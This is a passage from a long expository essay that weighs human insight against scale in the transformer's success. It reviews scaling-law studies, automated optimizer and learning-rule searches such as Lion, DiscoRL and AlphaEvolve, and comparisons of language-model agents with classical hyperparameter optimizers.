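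An architecture search can do the equivalent of looking further ahead by training candidates longer and at a larger size. In the illustration above, testing 100 candidates perfectly would gain as much as testing about two million with a ρ of 0.5. But a perfect test of an architecture is a full training run, so the search would need 100 full training runs.

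## Did the transformer win through human insight or through scale?

The transformer won through both human insight and scale. Researchers designed an architecture that improves unusually much with additional computation, and laboratories then scaled it up. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed, because the best estimates extrapolate from very small models.

### Brooks's reply to Sutton

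A week after Sutton's essay appeared, Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that machine learning had only moved human ingenuity elsewhere. He argues that people no longer tell a program what a stop sign looks like, but they design a particular network and a way of training it. They also assemble and label huge training sets, which he considers just as much a way of building in knowledge. He calls it "sleight of hand" to claim that AI then succeeds without people. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, applies the same argument to architecture search, which it says "simply shunts manual design into other processes", such as the design of the search space.

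Brooks is right that engineers move their ingenuity elsewhere, but doing so can also reduce how much of it each new system needs. A small group designed the transformer once, and thousands of teams have since reused it for text, images and sound.

Brooks's main example, convolution, is also less convincing now. He wrote that a network that had to learn for itself that an object can appear anywhere in a picture would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Vision transformers build in much less of this assumption and still became competitive. The blog essay *Rethink the Future of AutoML* mentions one that trained on about three billion images, more than 2,000 times as many as the standard ImageNet training set contains. So Brooks was right that leaving the assumption out would take much more computation, but laboratories were able to supply it. He also objected that chips were improving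 more slowly than before, but companies made up for this by buying far more of them.

### Could a search have found attention?

Architecture search provides better evidence for human insight, because the early searches covered convolutional and recurrent networks and could not have produced a transformer. Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues point out in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) that DARTS can find good convolutional networks but could never have reached a vision transformer. They say such narrow search spaces are arguably why people discovered attention-based networks first. The searches that used transformers, including So and colleagues', came after people had invented the architecture.

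Attention takes only a few elementary operations:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies its input by three weight matrices to get Q, K and V. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of positions, and dividing by √d, where d is the width of Q and K, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns each position's scores into shares that add up to 100%, which the network uses to take a weighted average of V. The formula is short, but Woehrle and colleagues note that a program that combines operations at random is unlikely to put softmax directly after the product of Q and K.

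They built a search space from such elementary operations and tested 1,000 candidates per search. Starting from nothing, the searches found small language networks that all link positions through variants of attention. On a collection of Shakespeare's plays, these networks were as good as a small transformer (perplexity 6.11 versus 6.14). On a harder collection of children's stories, they were far worse (18.4 versus 9.0).

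This is weak evidence that a search could have invented attention in 2016. The researchers already knew what a good design looked like when they chose the search space. Its only operations for combining information from different positions were convolution and attention-like operations, and the researchers had added one operation partly to make attention-like designs easier to build.

### Weak assumptions and parallel hardware

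The case for scale begins with the transformer's weak assumptions about which positions matter to each other. The LSTM, the standard recurrent network before it, has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer learns from data which positions to link. This is a handicap when data is scarce, because the network has to learn things that other designs build in, but it becomes an advantage when data is plentiful, because the network isn't limited by a built-in assumption that is only roughly true. *Rethink the Future of AutoML* gives this as a reason simple architectures succeed with enough data, although it reports no experiment of its own.

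The transformer also suits the chips laboratories use. Graphics processors perform thousands of multiplications at the same time, but an LSTM leaves much of that capacity idle because each step needs the memory from the previous one. During training, a transformer doesn't have to process a sequence one step at a time.

In exchange, the transformer has to compare every position with every other, which makes a million pairs for 1,000 tokens. In a large model, this is a small part of the computation. According to the operation counts in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the comparisons add about n / (12w) to the rest of the computation, where n is the number of tokens and w is the width of the model's layers. For 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, that is about 5%.

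All this fits the bitter lesson well, but the transformer matched the hardware by design. Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence so that the network could train in parallel.

### How much does a transformer's shape matter?

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out the weights that represent the vocabulary. They found that loss follows a power law in the number of weights N:

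loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by 5%, and multiplying it by 1,000 lowers the loss by 41%. The researchers then kept the number of weights fixed and changed the number of layers, their width, and the number of attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. The loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

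A 3% difference in loss corresponds to a substantial difference in compute. Kaplan and colleagues also found that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.05, so lowering it by 3% takes about 1.8 times as much compute. A badly chosen shape could therefore waste nearly half of the compute in a training run. Still, no choice of shape can reduce loss as much as making the model a thousand times larger.

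The finding that shape matters little applies only to different versions of the transformer, where somebody has already chosen the right basic operations. The same study found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a text as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

Later work revised two of Kaplan and colleagues' conclusions. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion weights and found that width should grow much faster than depth. By their formulas, a model with 100 times the compute should have 1.7 times as many layers, each 4.8 times as wide. Beyond a certain depth, more layers made the models worse. At the largest size, a model with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32 layers, or about 13% higher perplexity. The deeper model had 7% fewer weights, but by Kaplan and colleagues' formula this would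 raise the loss by only about half a percent. One pair of models is not much evidence, but it suggests that shape matters more in large models than Kaplan and colleagues thought.

The other revision concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. This rule became known as Chinchilla scaling, after one of their models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that attribute the earlier recommendation to small models, the omitted vocabulary weights and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

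### Measuring the gain from the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues studied why language models now need much less training compute to reach a given quality. An earlier study by Ho and others had estimated the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from a new method by how much less compute it needs to match the old one. For example, if a transformer trained with compute C/10 is as good as an LSTM trained with C, the gain is 10.

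The first experiments changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the activation function, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced that compute by a factor of less than 2. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

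Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and tuned the learning rate for each kind. They fitted the results to

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but to halve the avoidable part of its loss, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute and an LSTM about 31,000 times. A transformer with older components in place of several later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed how well it scales.

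The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore depends on scale. It was 7.9-fold at a loss that small models reach easily and 29-fold at a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. Multiplying the 2023 figure by 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 for all other changes gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%.

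These figures are very uncertain because the 2023 level is more than 10,000 times the compute used in the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, and a less careful way of making the same change gives 17 to 2.16 million. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent at all. On the other hand, the experiments used texts of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that LSTMs do relatively well on short texts.

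### Why the result supports both sides

The fitted curves also allow a rough estimate of what the new design and the additional compute would each have done alone. This table shows the avoidable part of the loss:

| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.31 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.76 |

At the smaller scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer lowers the loss by 0.56, while keeping the LSTM and giving it 1.3 million times as much compute lowers it by 2.05. By this measure, most of the improvement came from scale.

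The compute needed to close the gap supports the other side. The transformer's lead in loss is nearly the same at 10¹⁶ FLOP as at 1.3 × 10²², but an LSTM could catch up at the smaller scale with about 15 times as much compute. At the larger scale it would need about 3,600 times as much, or nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (This multiple is larger than the 352 above because it is based on what an LSTM needs to match the transformer's loss, instead of what a transformer needs to match the LSTM's.) That amount is feasible, at about seven times the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B, so without the transformer, language models might have reached the same quality later and at far greater expense. The delay would probably have been longer than these numbers suggest, because they count only operations and LSTMs use parallel chips badly.

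A defender of scale can add that most of the measured progress in algorithms would not have shown up without growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over the same period. A defender of insight can answer that compute did not give the transformer its better exponent, and that this one human invention mattered more than all the later refinements. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) supports the second point. Between 2019 and 2025, when every model recipe they tested was already a transformer, changes to the recipe brought only a 3.7-fold gain in small models, compared with a 12-fold gain from better data.

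Scale may also make good designs easier to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a very badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so researchers would need less judgement to see that the design was good. This is plausible, but someone would still have to build a transformer first.

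Architecture search would have had more trouble proposing the transformer than recognising it. In the earlier illustration of picking the best of N candidates, one standard deviation was a factor of 1.22 in efficiency, so the transformer's 7.9-fold gain, present even in tiny models, would be about ten standard deviations. Almost any proxy test on text would have revealed a gain that large. But a search may fail to find the transformer even in a space that contains it, as So and colleagues' searches from random designs showed.

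### Is human research also a search?

A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that the transformer did come from a search, in which thousands of researchers proposed designs, tried them in small experiments and discarded most of them. On this view, human design is itself a form of search, and it outperformed architecture search because it was larger and better.

Human ideas for changing the transformer had a high failure rate in tests by Narang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, which suggests that researchers are not very good at predicting which changes will help. The transformer may therefore be the best of a great many human attempts. If so, comparing it with the results of a few dozen architecture-search projects is unfair.

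Evidence on the size of this human search is patchy. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only 2.5 times as much as training the large transformer once. The search for the Evolved Transformer used about 70 times as much compute as those experiments.

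Barnett's estimates leave out the inventors' unpublished failed experiments and all the earlier research they built on. But the unpublished experiments would have had to use a great deal of compute to change the comparison. Vaswani and colleagues trained their published models on one machine with eight GPUs, which would have needed about 20 months to perform as many operations as the Evolved Transformer search. Google had other machines, so this does not rule out a large unpublished search, but the transformer's designers probably tested far fewer candidates than the Evolved Transformer search did.

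People also accept or reject many ideas without training anything. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations needed almost no compute, typically because they calculate the same result more efficiently. Their inventors could prove that the result was the same and had to test only the speed.

Companies now spend much more on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. Everything else therefore cost roughly three to nine times as much as the final runs. The search for better designs accounts for only part of that, because it also includes generating training data and training models that the companies never released. These figures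 don't measure how many researchers took part or how many ideas they dropped after a conversation.

Human research is therefore a search, but it apparently needs few tests for each success. Its advantage seems to come more from the range of things people can propose than from predicting which small changes will work. Translation researchers first added attention to recurrent networks, and Vaswani and colleagues then removed the recurrence. A program with a fixed list of parts can make either change only if someone has put the necessary parts on the list.

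Calling all of this "search" would also make the bitter lesson empty, because every hand-made design would then count as a victory for search. The engineers who chose Deep Blue's chess features proposed and tested ideas too. Sutton's claim is about methods that improve as computation grows. In 2017, more GPUs would have let an architecture search test more arrangements of the same parts. They would also have let human researchers run larger experiments, which help them recognise a good idea, but the ideas would still have come from people.

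The bitter lesson explains why the transformer displaced the LSTM as computation grew, and why refinements that looked important in small models added so little afterwards. It does not explain where the transformer came from, because it only gives a way to judge proposed architectures, by whether their advantage grows with compute. In 2017 it took people to come up with one that met that standard.

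## Did automated search do better when people fixed less in advance?

Automated search sometimes did better when people fixed less in advance, but its success depended at least as much on how accurately it could test candidates. If the disguised-knowledge reading of the bitter lesson is right, wider search spaces and more computation should bring rising returns. Four searches at Google between 2020 and 2025 tested this by going beyond the arrangement of layers to look for whole learning programs, a training rule, a reinforcement-learning rule and faster code.

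### AutoML-Zero: whole learning programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched over programs without assuming that the result would be a neural network. Each candidate program had three functions. Setup filled a small memory with starting values, Predict turned an example into an answer, and Learn used the correct answer to update the memory. Each instruction applied one of 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as adding numbers or taking a sine. The operations included no derivatives or machine-learning concepts.

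The search starts with empty programs and evolves them the way the AmoebaNet search evolved cells. It repeatedly picks a random group of programs, copies and changes the best one, and removes the oldest program in the population. A change adds or removes an instruction, alters what an instruction reads or writes, or replaces a whole function with random instructions. To test a new program, the system alternates Predict and Learn on training examples, then runs only Predict on new examples.

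The test was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with each photograph reduced from 3,072 numbers to at most 256. One processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, and the main experiments used 10,000 processes for five days.

Good programs are very rare in this space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method, and for harder tasks random search found nothing. But in 13 of 20 runs, evolution produced a program that beat a two-layer neural network designed by people. The best program reached 84.1% on full-size photographs, compared with 82.2% for the network. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and combined the weights from different stages of training, all of which people had already invented.

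A two-layer network is a weak baseline, and the search space could not express convolution. Real and colleagues also had to find and replace lines in some of the programs by hand after the search, because those lines calculated the learning rate from a quantity that happened to have a suitable value in the small tests.

They also measured how the results changed with computation, in a simplified version limited to the operations that an ordinary neural network needs:

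| Processes | Average accuracy, basic search | Average accuracy, improved search | Improved runs that beat a plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 73.8% | 53% |

A hundredfold increase in computation brought almost no improvement in the basic search. In the improved search, the second tenfold increase helped more than the first, as a defender of the bitter lesson would hope. But the improvements were human ideas: letting processes exchange programs, skipping programs equivalent to earlier ones, adding a second image collection and dropping weak candidates early.

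### Lion: a rule for training networks

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, kept neural networks and gradients and searched only for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. A candidate could have any number of lines and use any of 45 mathematical functions. They started the search from AdamW, the standard human-designed optimizer, after trying more than two million random programs and finding that even the best was much worse than AdamW.

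Each test took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days, a little over twice as many as the Evolved Transformer search. But the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger than the tests, and as the search went on, scores in the small tests sometimes kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. In one run this decline began 15% of the way through the search, and in another it began at 90%. Chen and colleagues therefore put promising programs through tests 10 and then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

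The winning program contained superfluous steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. The researchers removed these by hand and condensed the rest into Lion:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here g is the gradient for a weight w, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and λ sets how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero. AdamW also tracks the typical size of each weight's gradients and uses it to scale the steps. Lion uses only the sign, so it needs less memory and moves every weight by the same amount, apart from the pull towards zero.

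Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one vision transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, though the gain shrank to 0.7 points when training used heavily altered copies of the photographs. The gain was only 0.1 points on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Lion cut the compute for training an image model by up to 80%. Language models benefited less. Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a human-designed optimizer, although Lion's models did slightly better on benchmarks.

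The study also includes a rare comparison between a narrow and a wide search space. In 2017, Bello and others searched short formulas with fixed ingredients and found the optimizers PowerSign and AddSign. On a small vision transformer, both reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion. The older search could not change how an optimizer updates its running average, and Lion depends on such a change. The wider space therefore made it possible to find Lion, although Chen and colleagues also selected their candidates more carefully.

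*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that also arrived at sign-based updates, using training runs of only 500 steps. Google uses Lion in the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) still cites this use and adds that the sign function can keep some models from converging. Lion has not replaced human-designed optimizers in leading language models. Meta trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with AdamW, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, another human design.

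### DiscoRL: a rule for learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes in response to rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues had a program learn such a rule from simple tasks. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reports that attempts with minimal prior structure had not yet succeeded, and that a search constrained by an existing theory did better.

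DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) succeeded while leaving much more of its learning rule open. The rule is a neural network that starts out random. It determines how agents change their behaviour and what they predict, but nobody specifies what the predictions should mean. Many agents, each in its own game, learn with the same rule. The system then calculates how a small change to each of the rule's weights would have affected the agents' performance and adjusts the weights accordingly, so it doesn't have to propose candidate rules and test them one by one. People still chose the games, the form of the rule and the information available to it.

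The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. An independent reader's notes, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), give its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier human-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results. Disco57 also worked on games it had not learned from, and its advantage carried over to larger agents than those used to discover it.

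For Disco103, the researchers added the games from two harder collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They report that this rule was stronger, and that performance rose with the number, variety and difficulty of the games and with the total amount of experience. Because these factors grew together from 57 games to 103, that comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of computation. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU v3 cores, or 5,120 core-days.

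Other researchers' tests gave less favorable results. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed algorithm from the 2010s, on six tasks, and Disco103 did better on only two. But the agents were small, trained briefly and did not see the screen, whereas Oh and colleagues had tested the rule under very different conditions. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, had agents learn alongside partners that were also learning. In a cooperative cooking game, a human-designed method called MAPPO scored 18.5 with its usual partner. With unfamiliar partners, it scored only 3.0, while Disco103 scored 10.0. In a navigation task, Disco103 overtook MAPPO only when training lasted eight times as long.

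### AlphaEvolve: programs with an exact score

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) replaced random changes with changes proposed by language models. The user supplies a problem description, a working program and code that scores candidates automatically. The system gives some of the better programs so far to a language model, which rewrites parts of them. The system then runs the new versions and keeps the correct ones that score best. In principle, the search space includes any program. But the models learned from human-written code and text, so human knowledge enters through their proposals instead of through a fixed list of parts.

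One discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. Google DeepMind (2025) also reports a 23% speedup to a kernel (a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip) used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%. Google Cloud credits AlphaEvolve with a better way of scheduling work in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

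These problems suit the method because the evaluator can measure what the user wants. It can run a kernel on the real chip, time it and check the output, so nobody has to guess whether a gain will hold at full size. But writing the evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

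There is less evidence on how AlphaEvolve's results improve with more computation. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so at least some of those results did not require Google's scale.

### Openness, test cost and test accuracy

| | AutoML-Zero | Lion | DiscoRL | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
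| Left open | Whole learning program | Optimizer | Update rule and meaning of predictions | Any code the user marks for change |
| Starting point | Empty programs | AdamW | Random network | Working program |
| Cost of testing | Under a thousandth of a second per program | Up to 20 minutes per program | No separate tests; 5,120 core-days in total | Depends on the problem |
| Gap between test and use | Large | Very large | Moderate | Often none |
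| Best result | Beat a two-layer network | Beat AdamW on many image tasks | Beat human-designed rules on Atari | Improved code that Google uses |
| Effect of more computation | Rising returns after human improvements | Sometimes harmful | Better, along with more varied games | Less clear |

Fixing less in advance does not by itself predict success. AutoML-Zero fixed the least and produced the least useful result. AlphaEvolve also searches a very wide space. Its starting program is typically naive, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, but language models propose the changes, so it does not rely on random changes. The Lion search made random changes in a very wide space, but it started from AdamW, a strong human design, which kept it away from the vast majority of bad programs. Zhou and colleagues similarly guided their architecture search with a proven cell. By their count, their space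 held about 10¹⁰⁴ networks, compared with 10⁸ for NASNet's.

Tests that needed little compute were not enough either. AutoML-Zero's tests needed by far the least, which made evolution possible in a space where almost every program is useless, but the programs they selected were good at tiny tasks.

How accurately each test measured what people wanted fits the outcomes best. This accuracy also determines whether more computation helps. When a score measures exactly what people want, the best program found so far can only improve as the search continues. With a proxy test, a longer search also has more chances to find programs that exploit the difference between the test and the real task, as happened with Lion. DiscoRL fits this pattern too, because its agents learned in full games of the kind the researchers later used to judge the rule. But the four projects also differ in their goals, budgets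 and methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of test accuracy.

These results give some support to the disguised-knowledge reading. The search that produced Lion allowed changes that an earlier search had ruled out, and DiscoRL found useful predictions that nobody had defined. DiscoRL is also the best support here for Clune's argument that AI systems should learn their own learning rules. People fixed fewer of the parts in these projects, but they put more work into starting points, training games and evaluators.

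### The problem of selected successes

All four searches are well known because they found something, and researchers seldom publish an open search that found nothing. A company that runs a hundred searches will talk mainly about the best few. So even if all four results are sound, the average yield of such searches could be very low.

Some of the failures occurred within successful projects. None of AutoML-Zero's 100 improved runs with ten processes beat a plain network, and about half of 50 Lion runs began to overfit their small tests early on. Gaspard's own project is a rare published example of an open search that fell short. He replaced DiscoRL's human-designed games with random neural networks and learned a new rule from them. The rule beat an untrained one on all 26 games he tried but lost to DQN on most. His search used less than a hundredth of the experience used for Disco57, so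 its failure is weak evidence about what random games could achieve at scale.

Even the published comparisons usually don't test whether search does better when people fix less in advance. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that many researchers compare a discovered algorithm with human-designed ones, but few compare the methods of discovery with each other. A direct test would run the same search method in a narrow space and in a wider one that contains it, with equal computation and the same tests, and report every run. The four successes do refute the stronger claim that automated search can only rearrange what people have already built.

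## Do language-model agents search architectures better than the older methods?

Language-model agents propose better candidates than the older search programs did, but they have not clearly beaten good conventional optimizers. They also still evaluate most designs with small proxy tests. The agents write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. They can draw on much of the published literature and write any program, so they don't need a fixed list of parts.

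### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, had an agent improve the training of a small language model. He called the system autoresearch. The agent can edit only one file, a 630-line training script. It changes the script, trains the model for five minutes, measures the error on unseen text, and builds on the change if the error has fallen.

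Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. This is some evidence that changes found on one model also help a larger one, though the difference in size was small. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, said that autoresearch improved one of his company's models by 19% after 37 experiments overnight, but this is the company's own figure, based on its own data.

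Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the field that includes architecture search. He answered that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent is a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and can use the internet.

Karpathy is right that most earlier searches could only choose from a list, but AutoML-Zero and Primer also searched over programs. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched a transformer with a third of the training compute, a much larger saving than Karpathy's 11%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the projects started from different baselines. It is also unclear how much the agent's judgement contributed to Karpathy's result, since a conventional optimizer might have found an equal saving in 700 trials.

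### Agents against classical optimizers

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on Karpathy's task by comparing four classical optimizers, four methods based on language models, and a hybrid. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated every run with three seeds. In each trial, a model with about 50 million weights trained for five minutes.

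Most of the methods could change only 14 settings, which a program had extracted from Karpathy's script. Four concern the architecture: the number of layers, their width, the size of the attention heads, and which layers attend only to nearby text. The other ten are training settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes. One agent, set up like Karpathy's, could rewrite the whole script.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's original script scored about 0.991.

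| Method | Free to change | Best score, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 |
| TPE (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur (hybrid), Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
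| Centaur (hybrid), Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE, a method from 2011, splits past trials into good ones and the rest, estimates which settings are more common among the good ones, and tries more settings like those. It tied with the code-editing agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their averages differed by 0.0002, roughly a tenth of the variation between runs of each method. The agent did worse with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, and the classical methods found a similarly good configuration about four times as fast.

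The agent that could only choose settings did worse than random search. It made very small changes and settled early on a narrow range of settings.

The hybrid, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES, a classical optimizer that draws candidates from a probability distribution over settings. CMA-ES shifts this distribution towards settings that did well, and keeps track of its centre, size and shape. The shape records which settings should change together. On 30% of the trials, Centaur gives the language model the centre, size and shape, along with CMA-ES's latest candidate, the five best trials and the 20 most recent. The language model can replace the candidate, and it nearly always did. CMA-ES uses the result to update the distribution in either case.

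Ferreira and colleagues attribute Centaur's success to the different strengths of its two halves. CMA-ES is good at keeping track of past results. Only 16% of its trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random search. One of the language-model methods failed in 48% of its trials, although it had access to its earlier failures.

The language model can use knowledge of transformers and chips that CMA-ES would have to infer from scores alone. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the hardware, and switched every layer to a kind of attention that takes less compute because it covers only nearby text. That trial got the best score of the run so far.

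This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. In the run with that example, the language model chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions were no better on average than those of CMA-ES. The clearer benefit was stability, as the three runs of CMA-ES ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829, while Centaur's runs with Qwen3.5-27B were all close together. Replacing the language model's suggestions with random changes would test whether those stabilise the search too.

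Letting the language model choose more of the trials made the results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of them, the score was 0.9902 (lower is better), hardly better than the original script's. When a model with only 0.8 billion weights chose 10%, the score was 0.9744, nearly as good as when Claude Opus 4.6 chose 30%.

The comparison contradicts "totally useless", at least for automated methods in general, but it doesn't fully test Karpathy's claim. TPE and CMA-ES tune settings rather than design architectures, so they depended on Karpathy's script exposing the right settings. The language models had no access to papers or the internet, which he had named as an advantage of his agent. The code-editing agent also improved a good deal when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Qwen3.5-27B, and stronger models have come out since. Hutter, one of the researchers, helped invent SMAC, another classical method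 in the comparison.

### Do agents change architectures or only tune settings?

If agents mostly adjust learning rates, we can learn little about architecture search from their results. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked for 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Li could use 838 of these experiments to compare the effects of architecture and other settings. Among them, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the differences in accuracy, and other settings explained 6%. Architecture's share fell to 50% when Li gave every architecture equal weight.

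Li concludes that the agents were doing genuine architecture search, but they were mostly choosing among parts that people had designed: six pretrained networks to process the video frames, five kinds of layer to combine the frames over time, and four ways to summarise the result, for a total of 120 combinations. The choice of pretrained network mattered most. V-JEPA 2, which had learned from video, did far better than networks that had learned from still images. Among the experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the kind of layer on top explained only 3.5% of the differences in results.

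The 94% also measures how much the available options differ, which doesn't depend on the agents. On a second collection of videos, Li used 31 randomly chosen configurations without any agent, and architecture still explained 75% of the differences.

A comparison with random search is more informative. After 50 experiments, the agents' best design had an average precision of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), and random search's best had 0.965. This suggests that the agents were better than chance at picking promising options. However, Li elsewhere gives the best design's score as 0.9245, which is lower than both figures and makes the comparison hard to interpret.

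Returns fell quickly after that. Li fits the agents' best score after N experiments to

best score = a − b × N^(−0.11)

where a is the score the search would eventually approach and b is a constant. By this formula, it takes about 550 times as many experiments to halve the remaining gap. In one case the agents went beyond the menu by combining three pretrained networks, but the best of more than 50 such designs only ranked tenth.

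Software errors are another reason for caution. Li estimates that three bugs spoiled about 8,975 experiments before people found them. One bug made the system ignore the agents' choice of training objective, and the agents kept proposing and comparing objectives without noticing. Li is also connected to Orze, the software that ran the agents.

### ASI-ARCH and its law of discovery

ASI-ARCH, a system built by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other Chinese institutions, gives agents more freedom to design. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to look for better forms of linear attention. Doubling the length of a text only doubles the computation in linear attention, whereas it quadruples the number of comparisons in ordinary attention. The agents' task was to improve DeltaNet, a linear-attention design made by humans.

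One cycle of ASI-ARCH works as follows:

1. The system picks one of its ten best designs so far as a parent and four others as examples. It adds the three most relevant entries from a knowledge base of about 150, which the researchers compiled from some 100 papers on linear attention.
2. A language model explains an idea for a new design and writes the code. Other checks reject ideas that are too similar to earlier ones, as well as code with obvious faults.
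3. The system trains the network and sends any errors to a debugging agent.
4. Another language model analyses the results and stores its conclusions for later cycles.

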